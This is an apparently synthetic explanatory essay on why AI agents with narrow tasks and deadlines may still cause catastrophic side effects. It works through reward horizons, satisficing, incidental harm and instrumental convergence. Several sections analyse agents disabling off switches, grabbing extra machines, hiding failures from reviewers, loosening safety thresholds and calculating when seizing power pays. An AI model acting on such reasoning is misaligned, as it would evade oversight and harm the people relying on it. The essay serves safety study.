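# Why an AI agent with a narrow task and a deadline could still cause catastrophic side effects

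## Narrow tasks, deadlines and why they look safe

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings and choosing an action. Businesses use agents to book travel, repair software and run laboratory equipment, and most of these jobs are small and come to an end. The classic worry in AI safety is about agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible forever, because more power would almost always help with a goal like that. An agent that has to fix one fault by Friday seems different, and several researchers argue that it is. Others think it could still do enormous damage through its side effects, meaning changes it causes that are not part of the job.

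### Agents, objectives and horizons

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The *state* is the agent's situation at a given moment, such as the files on a computer and the messages in an inbox. An *action* is anything the agent can do to change the state, and a *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on the state. The *objective* is the quantity that designers build or train the agent to maximize. Training gives the agent's actions a score, called the *reward*, and adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

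In the basic version of this procedure, which Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes, training strengthens each action in proportion to its *return*, a sum of present and later rewards in which distant ones count for less:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

The symbol r_t stands for the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one, and if γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. Choosing γ is therefore one way to influence an agent's *horizon*, which is how far into the future consequences count in its objective.

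Engineers also use "horizon" to mean the number of steps a task requires, as in *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on language-model agents. An agent may need five thousand steps to tidy a database even though nothing after tonight counts in its objective.

### What "narrow, with a deadline" can mean

A task can be narrow in its subject matter, in how much success it calls for, or in its time horizon, and an agent can have any one of these limits without the others.

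The plainest kind of narrow task is one with limited subject matter. A translation program, for example, only turns sentences into other sentences. Its job is narrow even though doing it well draws on broad knowledge, including history, chemistry and sport.

Bounded success means that the objective has a maximum score. "Fill this cauldron" has one, unlike "make as many paperclips as possible". *Task (AI goal)*, an entry on Arbital, a website of essays about AI alignment, uses the cauldron to show that a maximum may do little to limit what an agent does. In its example, a magic broomstick from Disney's sorcerer's apprentice story scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full before 1 p.m. and 0 otherwise. Suppose the broomstick always follows the policy with the highest expected score. After a few buckets the cauldron looks full, but the broomstick's cameras could be faulty, so the probability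 of success is, say, 0.999. Each further bucket raises that probability slightly without ever bringing it to exactly 1. A policy that takes more effort therefore always has a slightly higher expected score, so the broomstick keeps adding water until the workshop floods.

Arbital's suggested fix is to require less of the broomstick, letting it follow any policy π for which E[U | π] ≥ 0.95, which here means at least a 95% chance of a full cauldron. An agent of this kind, called a *satisficer*, can fill the cauldron and stop, but it can also flood the workshop, because flooding meets the threshold too and the rule doesn't yet include an impact penalty to penalize side effects.

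A deadline may not limit an agent's horizon, though people tend to assume it does. Suppose a company tells an agent to finish a sales plan by Friday. If the agent's objective is the company's profit over the next decade, everything after Friday still counts. The horizon ends with the deadline if the objective is a mark that a manager enters on Friday evening and nothing later counts. Having money, allies or computing power on Saturday would then add nothing to the agent's score, but the score also wouldn't fall if the plan ruined the company on Monday. The agent would have no motive for a long power grab, and no motive to leave things in good order either. The satisficing broomstick has the same defect, since its rule would allow it to destroy the world after 1 p.m.

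Training a model in short episodes doesn't ensure that its goals are short-term either. An *episode* is, loosely, one round of training, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, defines it more strictly as the period beyond which training does not actively penalise a model for ignoring consequences. Suppose designers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. The model could acquire the goal of getting coins within ten minutes, or the goal of getting coins at any time. Both goals earn the same reward as long as the model never has to choose between coins now and coins later.

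Carlsmith gives reasons for and against expecting short training tasks to produce short-term objectives. "Solve this mathematics problem" has no built-in time limit, and a model that gets five minutes per problem may end up with an objective in which the solution still counts after the five minutes are over. But acting on that longer-term objective can lose the model reward in training, as when it spends its five minutes on a letter urging the world to solve the problem this century. Designers can also deliberately give models chances to pursue longer-term goals instead of the task and train against those that do, at least before a model understands the training process well enough to hide its objective.

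Developers can also be wrong about where an episode ends. Carlsmith recounts a 2020 experiment by David Krueger and colleagues in which each day's agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. If each day were a separate episode, training would favour taking the point. Policy gradients, a standard training method, produced agents that did so. Q-learning, another standard method, keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, and in this test it was designed to ignore rewards from later days. With some settings, it still produced agents that cooperated almost 90% of the time. The likely reason is that a cooperating agent tends to act on days that follow cooperation, when it receives the 10 points, so cooperation is associated with a higher average reward.

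*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* tentatively estimates that, in the near future, a model that pursues reward itself has a 55% chance of caring only about reward in the current episode and a 45% chance of also caring about reward beyond it. These nearly even odds are one informed guess.

### The case that bounded agents are safe

Whatever the doubts about training, an agent whose objective really is bounded might be safe for general reasons. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) pictures advanced AI as a large set of services, each of which delivers a limited result on a limited budget in a limited time. Drexler starts from two ideas of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal, and instrumental convergence holds that a wide range of goals give an agent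 reason to preserve itself, acquire resources and improve its own abilities. Drexler argues that if any goal can go with high intelligence, so can a small one, and that an agent has reason to seek resources and preserve itself only if its goal concerns the future. Pursuing long-term advantages brings no net benefit to a job that ends soon and wastes resources, so developers can train agents not to do it. Society could still carry out large projects, because developing, testing, running and upgrading a service are themselves jobs of limited scope and duration.

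Drexler reports a case that is awkward for his own argument. Around 1990, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that converting every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery could serve the narrow goal of playing the best possible chess. Drexler's reasoning handles this case if the chess program has a time limit and a budget, but the goal of playing the best possible chess includes neither. His reasoning also depends on training that penalizes waste. If the score ignores how much money or computing power an agent used, much of the pressure against detours is gone.

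A related argument is that an agent with a narrow task has little to gain from seizing power. Suppose an agent controls a paperclip factory and is told to make one paperclip. It scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and switching on the machine works 99% of the time. Conquering the world first could add at most 0.01 to its expected score, and would add nothing unless the whole plan, including the conquest, worked more than 99% of the time. With an open-ended objective, the possible gain has no such limit, so even a small chance of conquest might be worth taking. Time limits strengthen the argument. An agent with one minute probably cannot build a secret army of machines, and an agent with a month cannot spend twenty years posing as harmless while it gathers power. Designers can split a long job into pieces that are each too short for a takeover. They can also add a spending cap and a ban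 on causing deaths, which hinder a takeover far more than they hinder making paperclips.

This argument makes outright conquest a poor plan for a small order. But an agent that maximises its expected score still has reason to pursue the missing 0.01, and it can do so through easier steps than conquest, such as building a spare factory or disabling its off switch. A large order leaves more room for failure, which gives the agent more reason to take such steps. The added conditions may also fail together, since a trick that gets an agent past one barrier may get it past the next. The argument also covers only deliberate takeover. Killing a great many people by accident takes far less skill than subduing everyone, so a ceiling that rules out conquest as a strategy may leave the accident rate unchanged.

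*Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay Mateusz wrote in early 2025 at the research group Convergence Analysis, proposes limiting a system's abilities instead. It calls for systems strong enough to bring large benefits in one field but too weak in other respects to cause a catastrophe, a range it names the "Goldilocks Zone". AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, already fits this description. For each system, developers would have to state how large its effects can be and how easily people can interrupt them, both inside and outside the field. A laboratory assistant that searches for drugs, for example, would need to understand the literature and design experiments, but it would have to lack skill at persuasion and the computer engineering needed to copy itself elsewhere.

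The essay leaves open whether the zone exists for harder work. It identifies "high-risk" fields, such as medical research and software for life-critical systems, where useful abilities are hard to separate from harmful ones. The essay was optimistic partly because the abilities of language models in early 2025 were uneven, and that reason is now weaker. According to *The Horizon Gap*, by August 2026 frontier models could solve in a single pass reasoning problems that would have been research contributions a few years earlier.

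Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, also sees some safety advantage in limited tasks. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts two kinds of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities across many fields. A "Sovereign" pursues long-term goals on its own authority. A task-directed AGI carries out a series of human orders, each achievable with limited effort, and can ask its user questions before and during the work. Describing one job safely, even "cure cancer" without killing the patients, may be easier than describing everything people value. On this view, building a task-directed AGI instead of a Sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The system could also work with limited abilities, though Yudkowsky warns in *Limited AGI* that abilities are hard to limit selectively. A general system doesn't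 have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so designers can't simply weaken one and leave the other strong.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith also expects short horizons to help, because they give an agent less time to gain power and less reason to behave well now in order to gain power later. But he doubts that people will settle for agents limited to short horizons, because factories, companies and experiments need management over years. He notes too that the span of time "short enough to be safe" can change as an agent becomes able to do more within it.

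### The opposing thesis, and what would make the harm catastrophic

On the opposing view, small jobs and short horizons weaken an agent's motive for a long campaign to gain power, but the agent can cause great harm without such a campaign. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to move its patient records to a new system by Friday. The agent may cause *incidental harm*, which does nothing to help the job, for instance by overloading a network that the intensive care ward also uses. It may take *instrumental actions*, which make success more likely, such as granting itself administrator rights or silencing an alarm that would pause the transfer. Or it may manipulate the *judge*, the person or system that decides whether the work counts as a success, perhaps by hiding the failed transfers where the manager who signs off the job won't look. None of this requires malice or a desire for power. Standard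 success metrics may also miss it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security research, observes that an agent can complete a task after taking unnecessary risks that these metrics do not penalise.

Harm is "catastrophic" if it kills or ruins people in very large numbers, or if nobody can contain or reverse it. A crippled hospital network is a disaster for its patients, but it is a smaller harm than this. There is no agreed threshold. Mateusz deliberately leaves "unacceptable damage" vague and treats catastrophe as the central example. Carlsmith more usefully contrasts a bridge failure or plane crash, where the harm is limited and stays in one place, with an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory and becomes harder to contain as it spreads.

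To cause a catastrophe as a by-product of a small job, an agent needs capability, access and scale. The capability can be specialised: a system that is good only at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread widely, and one that is good only at biology could design a virus. Access is whatever connects the agent to things that matter, such as a network, a laboratory or a set of passwords. People already rely on limiting access, for example when they hire a contractor but keep the company bank account out of reach. That precaution works only if the contractor lacks the skill to hack into the account, and a capable agent may, partway through a job, gain access its designers never meant it to have.

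The scale of the harm depends on what the side effects reach. They may spread by themselves, as a virus does, or damage something millions of people depend on, such as an electricity grid. Many copies of one agent may also make the same mistake at once. Even a very clever agent has almost no way to cause a catastrophe if it is translating a letter on a computer with no network connection, but an agent rebalancing a national grid could cause one at any point, even if it has only an hour to work.

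## Incidental harm to whatever the objective leaves out

The simplest way an agent can do damage on a short job is by ruining something its objective leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of practical research problems about machine learning accidents, gives the standard example. A designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water is in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer and the reward covers only the box.

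The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such accident in advance. Amodei and colleagues connect this to the frame problem, an old puzzle about how to describe the effects of an action compactly. To tell a logic-based program that someone has moved a box, a programmer has to state where the box is now and also every fact that stayed the same, such as that the lamp is still on and the door is still shut. Similarly, the robot's designer wants the box on the other side of the room and nearly everything else left as it was, but "everything else" is far too long to write out. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also calls it impractical to penalise every bad effect explicitly.

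In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise list several ordinary reasons why people leave things out of goals. A user may not think of a vase the agent could break, or may not know which features of the world the system can represent. Sometimes the system can't represent the feature at all. Other users expect the machine to fill the gaps with common sense, as a person would. In one of the paper's examples, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and the oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The truck could fix most of this by cleaning up a few patches, but its goal is only to reach the factory, so it has no reason to.

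### From a zero price to real damage

An objective gives each feature of the world a weight, which is how much the objective rises when that feature improves by one unit. Any feature the objective leaves out has a weight of zero. The agent will give up any amount of such a feature for even a tiny gain in one with a nonzero weight, though it has no reason to harm the omitted feature for its own sake.

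Suppose a warehouse agent scores one point for each crate it moves within 60 minutes, up to 100 crates. A careful route takes 62 minutes for the whole load, so the agent would move only about 97 crates (100 × 60/62) before the deadline. A fast route moves all 100 in 60 minutes but wrecks a fire door. The agent takes the fast route because it scores about three more points and the objective gives the door no value, even though the owner may well value the door, and the people it protects, above everything else in the building. The agent would spare the door if the objective subtracted more than about three points for wrecking it.

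With a deadline of 62 minutes, both routes score 100, so the agent has no reason either to wreck the door or to spare it, and its choice depends on how the program breaks ties. But if a forklift might stall for a minute, the fast route has a better expected score because it would otherwise finish two minutes early. A longer job does not by itself remove the reason to wreck the door. With 1,000 crates and 600 minutes, the careful route moves about 968 crates and the fast route moves them all.

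Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to suit themselves, and a disruption could improve those surroundings but is more likely to make them worse.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014) that if an objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, optimising it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only some of them, and all the attributes draw on the same limited resources. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the agent can raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources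 to increase one that counts. So if the optimisation settles anywhere, it settles where every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two into the objective. Because attention and screen space are limited, the model caps the sum of the squares of the four quantities at 100. If the quantities start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, their total value is 16. As the system pushes the first two up to 5, the other two fall to 5 and the total rises to 20, the highest possible, so designers who checked the total during this stage would see only improvement. The system keeps going because its own score is still rising. If no quantity can fall below zero, it ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0,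 for a total of 14.1, which is worse than the start.

The lower the neglected attributes can go, the worse the end state can be. A vase, for example, can't get much worse than broken. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the attributes' minimum is low enough and pushing the world far enough in any direction always leads to an impossible or undesirable state.

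### What a deadline adds

In the crate example, the tight deadline made a shortcut worth taking. A deadline has two more effects if it also sets the agent's horizon.

If an agent's objective counts only what happens before its deadline, later harm doesn't lower the agent's score, even if the objective penalizes that kind of harm. Suppose a factory agent has to empty a tank of solvent by 5 p.m., and its objective subtracts a million points for each person who falls ill before then. Pumping the solvent to a treatment plant would take until six. Dumping it in the lake takes ten minutes, and people who drink the water fall ill three weeks later, so the agent loses no points for them. If the solvent made people ill before 5 p.m., the same penalty would keep the agent from dumping it. A deadline can therefore steer an agent away from quick harms and towards slow ones, which are often harder to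 trace and reverse.

An agent can also sacrifice anything that matters only later without doing worse at its task. It can delete backups to free disk space, and skip maintenance or run a machine past its safe limit to save time. The fire door is another example, since it matters only if there is a fire, and there probably won't be one during that hour.

The obvious remedy is to make the objective count later consequences, but then someone has to decide when to measure them. Counting them also gives the agent a stake in what happens in the weeks after the deadline, which it didn't have under the short horizon.

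The other effect is that whatever the agent sets running may continue after the deadline. A commenter in *Drive-less AIs and experimentation*, an online discussion about building AI with a deliberately small scope, considers an agent that must make as many paperclips as possible within a fixed period. Its best plan may be to build machines that make both paperclips and more machines. The agent would have no reason to give these machines a time limit, because a limit adds no paperclips within the period. In practice a limit would work against its goal, since a stopping mechanism takes time to design and might go off early.

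Another participant in the discussion asks why an AI would respect the exact specification of a paperclip but ignore the specification of how long to work. The agent can respect both by switching itself off on time and leaving the machines running. The time limit determines which paperclips count towards its score, but doesn't restrict what the machines do afterwards.

Self-copying makes this much worse. If an agent starts a program that doubles its number of copies every hour, there will be 1,024 copies at the end of a ten-hour job. A day later, if the program has found enough computers and nobody has stopped it, there will be about 17 billion. Even a very small task could start this kind of growth. In the discussion's opening example, an AI has to turn a green ball red and has paint and brushes available, but it might decide to create a bacterium that makes dye instead. The ball turning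 red would not stop the bacteria from dividing.

Operators can add the missing stopping point themselves. They can run everything the agent starts on a rented machine and wipe it at the deadline, or issue passwords that expire. This works as long as the agent's programs stay on that machine and need those passwords.

### When the harm stays small

Most incomplete instructions do not lead to disaster. Economists have long pointed out that employment contracts leave out nearly everything, yet people still do useful work under them. The theory of incidental harm has to explain this as well.

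One explanation is that an agent damages the things it gives no weight to only when it gains something by doing so. The result about minimums depends on all the attributes competing for the same resources, and many things in the world do not compete with crates. The warehouse agent gains nothing by harming the paintings in a museum across town. Incidental harm should therefore fall mostly on things that share the job's space, machinery, money or network. This is reassuring about a forklift but less so about an agent that can rent computers and hire people, because its job can affect much more of the world.

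A modest target helps too. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions whether Russell's claim holds for an agent that is not maximising anything. Suppose a factory makes 10 widgets by its usual method and 15 if someone runs it efficiently, and the agent's target is exactly 15. Efficient production is enough, so the agent seems to have no need to push anything else to extremes. But machines break down and suppliers let factories down, so the number of widgets, v, varies. If the agent's score is −(v − 15)², its expected score is

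E[−(v − 15)²] = −Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

Ordinary good work brings the second term to zero. The first term, the variance, falls whenever the agent makes production more predictable, for instance by building spare capacity or taking control of its suppliers. These instrumental actions use up whatever the objective leaves out. The agent has a reason to seek a variance close to zero, which is an extreme value even though the target of 15 seems modest.

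Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a more encouraging result about small steps. They assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it changes only what it must to make its gain, and that the objective includes the attributes people care about most at the outset. Every gain in the objective is then a real gain, as long as the agent stays close enough to the starting state. In the recommender example, this is where the total climbs from 16 towards 20. If people revise the objective before the agent leaves that region, they can repeat this process and keep improving. This is good theoretical support for giving agents short jobs with a review after each one.

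The result depends on conditions that a deadline does not guarantee. The agent must change the world slowly compared with the time people need to react, but a deadline limits how long the agent acts, not how much it changes in that time. The result also assumes that change is smooth. Advertising revenue can rise a little at the expense of a little diversity, but a fire door is either intact or wrecked, so one action can take the agent straight out of the safe region. Without the further assumption of efficiency, the agent might in the worst case destroy a huge amount of something for a negligible gain, and the best available guarantee comes from switching it off immediately, which achieves nothing.

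### Capability and copies

The same objective can be harmless in a weak agent and dangerous in a strong one. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) illustrates this with the goals "filter spam in this account" and "cure this person's cancer". A weak system sorts messages and looks for compounds that attack tumours, because it can do little else. A very powerful one could also stop the spam by shutting down the internet, or destroy the cancer by destroying every cell in the patient's body. Designers can add clauses against killing people, then against imprisoning them, but each increase in power gives the system new ways to meet the goal, so they have to keep adding more.

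*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that catastrophe comes from competence. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, for example, just falls over and lies on the floor. The paper's more practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective is based on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A competent agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would struggle to write a change that the utility's staff would accept.

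That last step relies on the staff being a barrier that takes skill to pass. Random behaviour is safe behind such a barrier, but an agent with direct control of the switches could black out a city by mistake.

Marklund and colleagues also estimate how much a designer would have to tell a highly capable agent to keep it safe. Write r\* for what the designer wants and r̂ for the objective the agent actually gets. Their lower bound has the form

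I(r\*; r̂) ≥ D / p

The left side measures, in bits, how much information the objective gives about the designer's wishes. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over the situations the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. The number p is the highest of these chances. If p is one in a million, the designer needs roughly a million fallback outcomes, because any one of them will probably be unattainable. In the grid example, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

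The same paper contains a hopeful theorem called "Goldilocks' Law". Under a mild condition, pursuing even an objective that carries very little information can be better than leaving things as they are, provided the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The theorem shows that a suitable limit exists, but not what it is. It is a formal analogue of the "Goldilocks Zone" that Mateusz hoped to find for real systems.

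Agents that aren't very capable can still cause serious harm if there are enough of them. Suppose five million homes each run a copy of the same agent, told to have the bath water hot by 7 a.m. as cheaply as possible. The cheapest plan is to heat the water as late as possible, so that it has no time to cool, and every copy chooses it. If each heater draws 3 kilowatts, demand jumps by 15 gigawatts at almost the same moment, roughly the output of fifteen large nuclear reactors. None of the objectives includes the stability of the grid, and no single heater affects it noticeably. Five million people would have spread the demand out by getting up at different times and sometimes forgetting the heater, but the agents act together because they run the same program and have the same deadline.

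### Whether understanding human norms prevents it

The argument so far treats the objective as a formula with only a few features. But current agents run on language models, which have learned a great deal about what people value. *Be Considerate* (2021) repeats Russell's example of a robot that goes to fetch coffee and kills everyone standing between it and the counter. A modern language model would identify this as something nobody meant.

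*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* shows how much such understanding contributes. If someone asks for help getting an elderly mother out of a burning building, a human helper assumes that she should come out alive. The essay imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies, with no such assumptions built in. As a safeguard, its makers have added a button for the user to press if he regrets the outcome, and they have designed the device to strongly avoid outcomes in which the button is pressed. A burning beam then kills the user before he can reach the button. The safeguard fails because the makers penalized pressing the button but not the regret itself.

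A model that has learned human norms assigns value to many things that nobody listed. This considerably weakens the case for catastrophe, including the argument from the information bound. The first version of that bound assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version lets similar outcomes share a value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the amount of information needed would still be enormous. But this version treats the groups of outcomes as independent of one another, while a single human norm can apply to many groups. "Don't kill anyone," for example, rules out an immense range of very different outcomes, and a model can learn it from ordinary text.

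A model can learn a norm without giving it much weight in its decisions. It can recite the fire regulations and still take the fast route through a fire door if its training rewarded delivering crates on time. Learning from human text makes the model less likely to use the door, but later training on a score that counts only crates weakens that effect, because each run through the door scores slightly higher. Developers often keep the model close to its earlier behaviour during this later training, which should preserve some of its tendency to avoid the door.

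Current agents complete some tasks without side effects and cause harm on others. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), Chen, Wei and colleagues tested frontier agents on coding tasks chosen because earlier agents had caused harm on them. The agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing that harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covered a broader range of office tasks and found an unauthorised change in 4.1% of successful runs where the request was unambiguous. *AM-Bench* (2026) advises users to state what an agent may touch rather than rely on it to infer the limits from the goal.

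Norms probably protect best against familiar harms. A model's training data includes thousands of complaints about broken vases and blocked fire exits, but much less about programs that keep copying themselves after the job is over, or about millions of copies of a model acting in the same minute. Heating the bath water just before 7 a.m. breaks no norm in any one of the five million homes, even if doing it in all of them at once causes harm.

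## Instrumental actions before the deadline

Instrumental actions, such as gaining resources or preventing interruption, help an agent complete its task, whereas breaking a vase doesn't help it move a box across a room. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which Clark quotes in *The Veto Variable* (2026), warns that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other people's machines and seek resources regardless of the danger to others. Omohundro calls these drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so nobody has to program them.

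In his 2012 paper on instrumental convergence, Bostrom lists five aims that would help with a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue: staying in operation, keeping the same goal, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Neither argument includes a deadline, and an agent with a small goal and a few hours to reach it might seem to have little use for any of these aims.

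### An agent is never quite certain that it has finished

The broomstick kept adding water because it could never be certain that the cauldron was full. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a similar case, in which an AI is told to make a fixed number of paperclips. The AI may have miscounted, or its memory may be faulty, so if checking again and making spares have no downside for it, it keeps doing both. It can use up enormous resources this way long after the job is finished.

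*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) adds that the broomstick might also be unsure whether the cauldron has a leak or whether "full" means slightly above the brim.

Suppose an agent has to restore a crashed database by six o'clock. It scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and it has a 0.99 chance of success on the computer its owner provided. It could also take over forty idle machines in the accounts department and try different repairs on all of them, which would raise the chance to 0.999 and its expected score by 0.009. If the objective includes no penalty for taking the machines, the agent takes them, even if the accounts department needs them for that night's payroll.

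A penalty of 0.01 would stop the agent from taking the machines. Even a much smaller penalty prevents endless precautions, because each precaution tends to gain less than the last. Going from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds only 0.0009, so with a penalty of 0.001 for every extra step, the agent would take the machines and then stop. But somebody has to decide in advance which steps to penalize, and people forget some of them, just as they forget things when they list what the agent must not break.

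The limit on the goal may also not apply to every part of the system. Soares points out that a large system with a modest overall goal may contain components that maximise something else, such as memory savings, and these can act like open-ended agents.

### Staying switched on

Interruption can threaten a job far more than a faulty sensor does. Let p be the chance that the agent succeeds if nobody intervenes, and q the chance that somebody stops it before it finishes. Its expected score is p(1 − q), so disabling the off switch would raise that score by pq. If there is a 1% chance in each hour that somebody stops the agent, q is about 9.6% for a ten-hour job and 0.17% for a ten-minute job. A shorter job reduces the gain but doesn't eliminate it. Once the deadline has passed and nothing more counts toward the score, the agent gains nothing by staying on.

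Clark argues that this holds for almost any goal. If the goal takes time to achieve, the chance that humans will override the agent lowers its expected success, so the agent can gain by making an override less likely. It might remove the overseers, influence them, make itself indispensable, or comply so well that they never use the switch. The best choice depends on the downsides of each, and sometimes none is worth trying. Clark's argument covers only an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction. An agent that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason to leave the switch alone, because an attempt to stop it is evidence that it is doing something wrong.

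Designers could change the objective so that, once somebody presses the switch, the agent scores for being suspended instead of for doing the job. Soares explains that this gives the agent a reason to cause or prevent the press, whichever makes it easier to score well. Designers can remove that reason by adjusting the objective so that the expected score is the same either way. But the agent then acts as if nobody will ever press the switch. It wouldn't tamper with the switch, but it would approve a software update that deleted the switch as unused code. In 2017 Soares knew of no method that left the agent indifferent to whether the switch was pressed and also gave it a reason to keep the switch working.

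### What a deadline rules out

Instrumental actions take time, and a deadline limits how much time there is. Suppose T hours remain and the agent's score is the amount of work it completes. At its normal speed, it completes T hours' worth. If it first spends b hours making itself k times as fast, it completes k(T − b). The preparation pays when k(T − b) > T, which rearranges to

b < T(1 − 1/k)

If an agent has ten hours left and a plan that would triple its speed, preparing the plan lets it get more done by the deadline as long as the preparation takes less than about 6.7 hours. With one hour left, the limit is 40 minutes. For a plan that makes the agent only 10% faster, the limit is about 55 minutes out of the ten hours. However large the speedup, preparation must take less time than the agent has left, so a ten-hour deadline rules out every plan that needs ten hours of preparation. It still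 allows quick plans such as renting more servers, which takes minutes.

The plan may also fail. Suppose a plan to triple the agent's speed works half the time, and a failed attempt wastes only the hours spent on it. Afterwards the agent works twice as fast on average, and the limit falls from 6.7 hours to 5. If a failed attempt gets the agent switched off with nothing completed, the limit falls to 3.3 hours. Good monitoring therefore reinforces a deadline by ruling out some plans that would otherwise be quick enough.

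The inequality counts hours on the clock, and a faster agent gets more done in each of them. Suppose a plan needs B hours of human work and the agent works s times as fast as a person. Then b = B/s, and the condition becomes

B < sT(1 − 1/k)

The ten-hour deadline leaves room for 6.7 hours of preparation if the agent works at human speed, but for the equivalent of 667 hours, or about four months of full-time work, if it works a hundred times as fast. Operators who install a faster model and keep the same deadline therefore give it time for many more plans.

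Some steps take the same amount of time no matter how fast the agent works. A bank transfer may not arrive until morning, and a supplier may need three days to deliver. Deadlines therefore limit plans that depend on people and physical goods more than plans that an agent can carry out entirely on computers.

Gains can also compound. If an agent could double its speed with each hour it spent gathering resources, then after n hours of preparation it would complete 2ⁿ(10 − n) hours' worth of work by a ten-hour deadline. It would complete the most by preparing for eight or nine of the ten hours, which yields 512 hours' worth of work, compared with 10 if it started the task immediately.

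But most narrow jobs are fixed in size. Suppose a job takes 15 hours at normal speed and is due in 10. The agent can't finish on time at that speed, so it has a strong reason to triple its speed if it can do so within five hours, since the job would then take the other five. If the job takes only six hours, the agent has four hours left over and can spend them on extra precautions that raise its chance of success from 0.99 to 0.999. Operators can remove the spare hours by stopping the agent as soon as it delivers a result, though that gives it a reason to delay delivery.

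### When taking power is worth the risk

An agent with enough time to gain power may still do better without it. In a later essay, Carlsmith lists the conditions for an AI to "go rogue", meaning that it seeks power in ways its designers didn't intend. The AI has to be able to plan, its behaviour has to come from that planning, and it has to follow a plan through. It also has to consider going rogue, because a system that never searches for such plans won't carry one out, even if it would have benefited.

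The AI must also care about the results of its actions over a long enough horizon. In Carlsmith's example of a coding task due in ten minutes, hacking into extra computers might help in principle, but there might not be time. The AI needs enough time to gain power and then use it, so k in the inequality multiplies only the hours left after the AI has gained power.

Finally, the rogue option has to be better than the best ordinary one. Carlsmith compares this to an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking the company's payment system, with an even chance of success. The decision depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money if she has to live on the run, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how badly she wants to avoid being caught. On a single scale, the comparison is roughly

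p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

where p is the chance of success, A is the value of the power, I is the agent's dislike of what it must do to get it, F is how bad failure would be, and S is the value of carrying on as normal.

The agent restoring the database is in the same position as the factory agent with an order for one paperclip. If a failed attempt to seize power scores 0, the attempt is worthwhile only with a better than 99% chance of success. But the agent may lose nothing if it fails to take over the forty idle machines. It can return to its original computer and still have a 99% chance of finishing the task, so any chance of getting the machines makes the attempt worthwhile. Carlsmith's conditions therefore give a strong reason to doubt that a small, hurried agent would take a desperate gamble, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would take a low-risk step it can abandon if it fails.

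Carlsmith thinks that many tasks people want from AI have time horizons too short to reward large-scale power-seeking, even by very competent agents. One exception is an AI so powerful that it could easily take over by many routes. Even a slight benefit might be enough to motivate a takeover, because the AI would hardly need to consider failure and could probably find a route that none of its inhibitions blocked. An AI could also have a longer time horizon than its designers intended. For example, a model trained to be harmless might come to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

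### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put part of the argument into mathematics. They study an agent that moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as the agent's ability to achieve many different goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

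V\* is the highest discounted total of rewards the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which is excluded. E is the average over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. If shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, the agent's power there is ½, the average of one random number. An agent that can reach either of two states and stay in the better one has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

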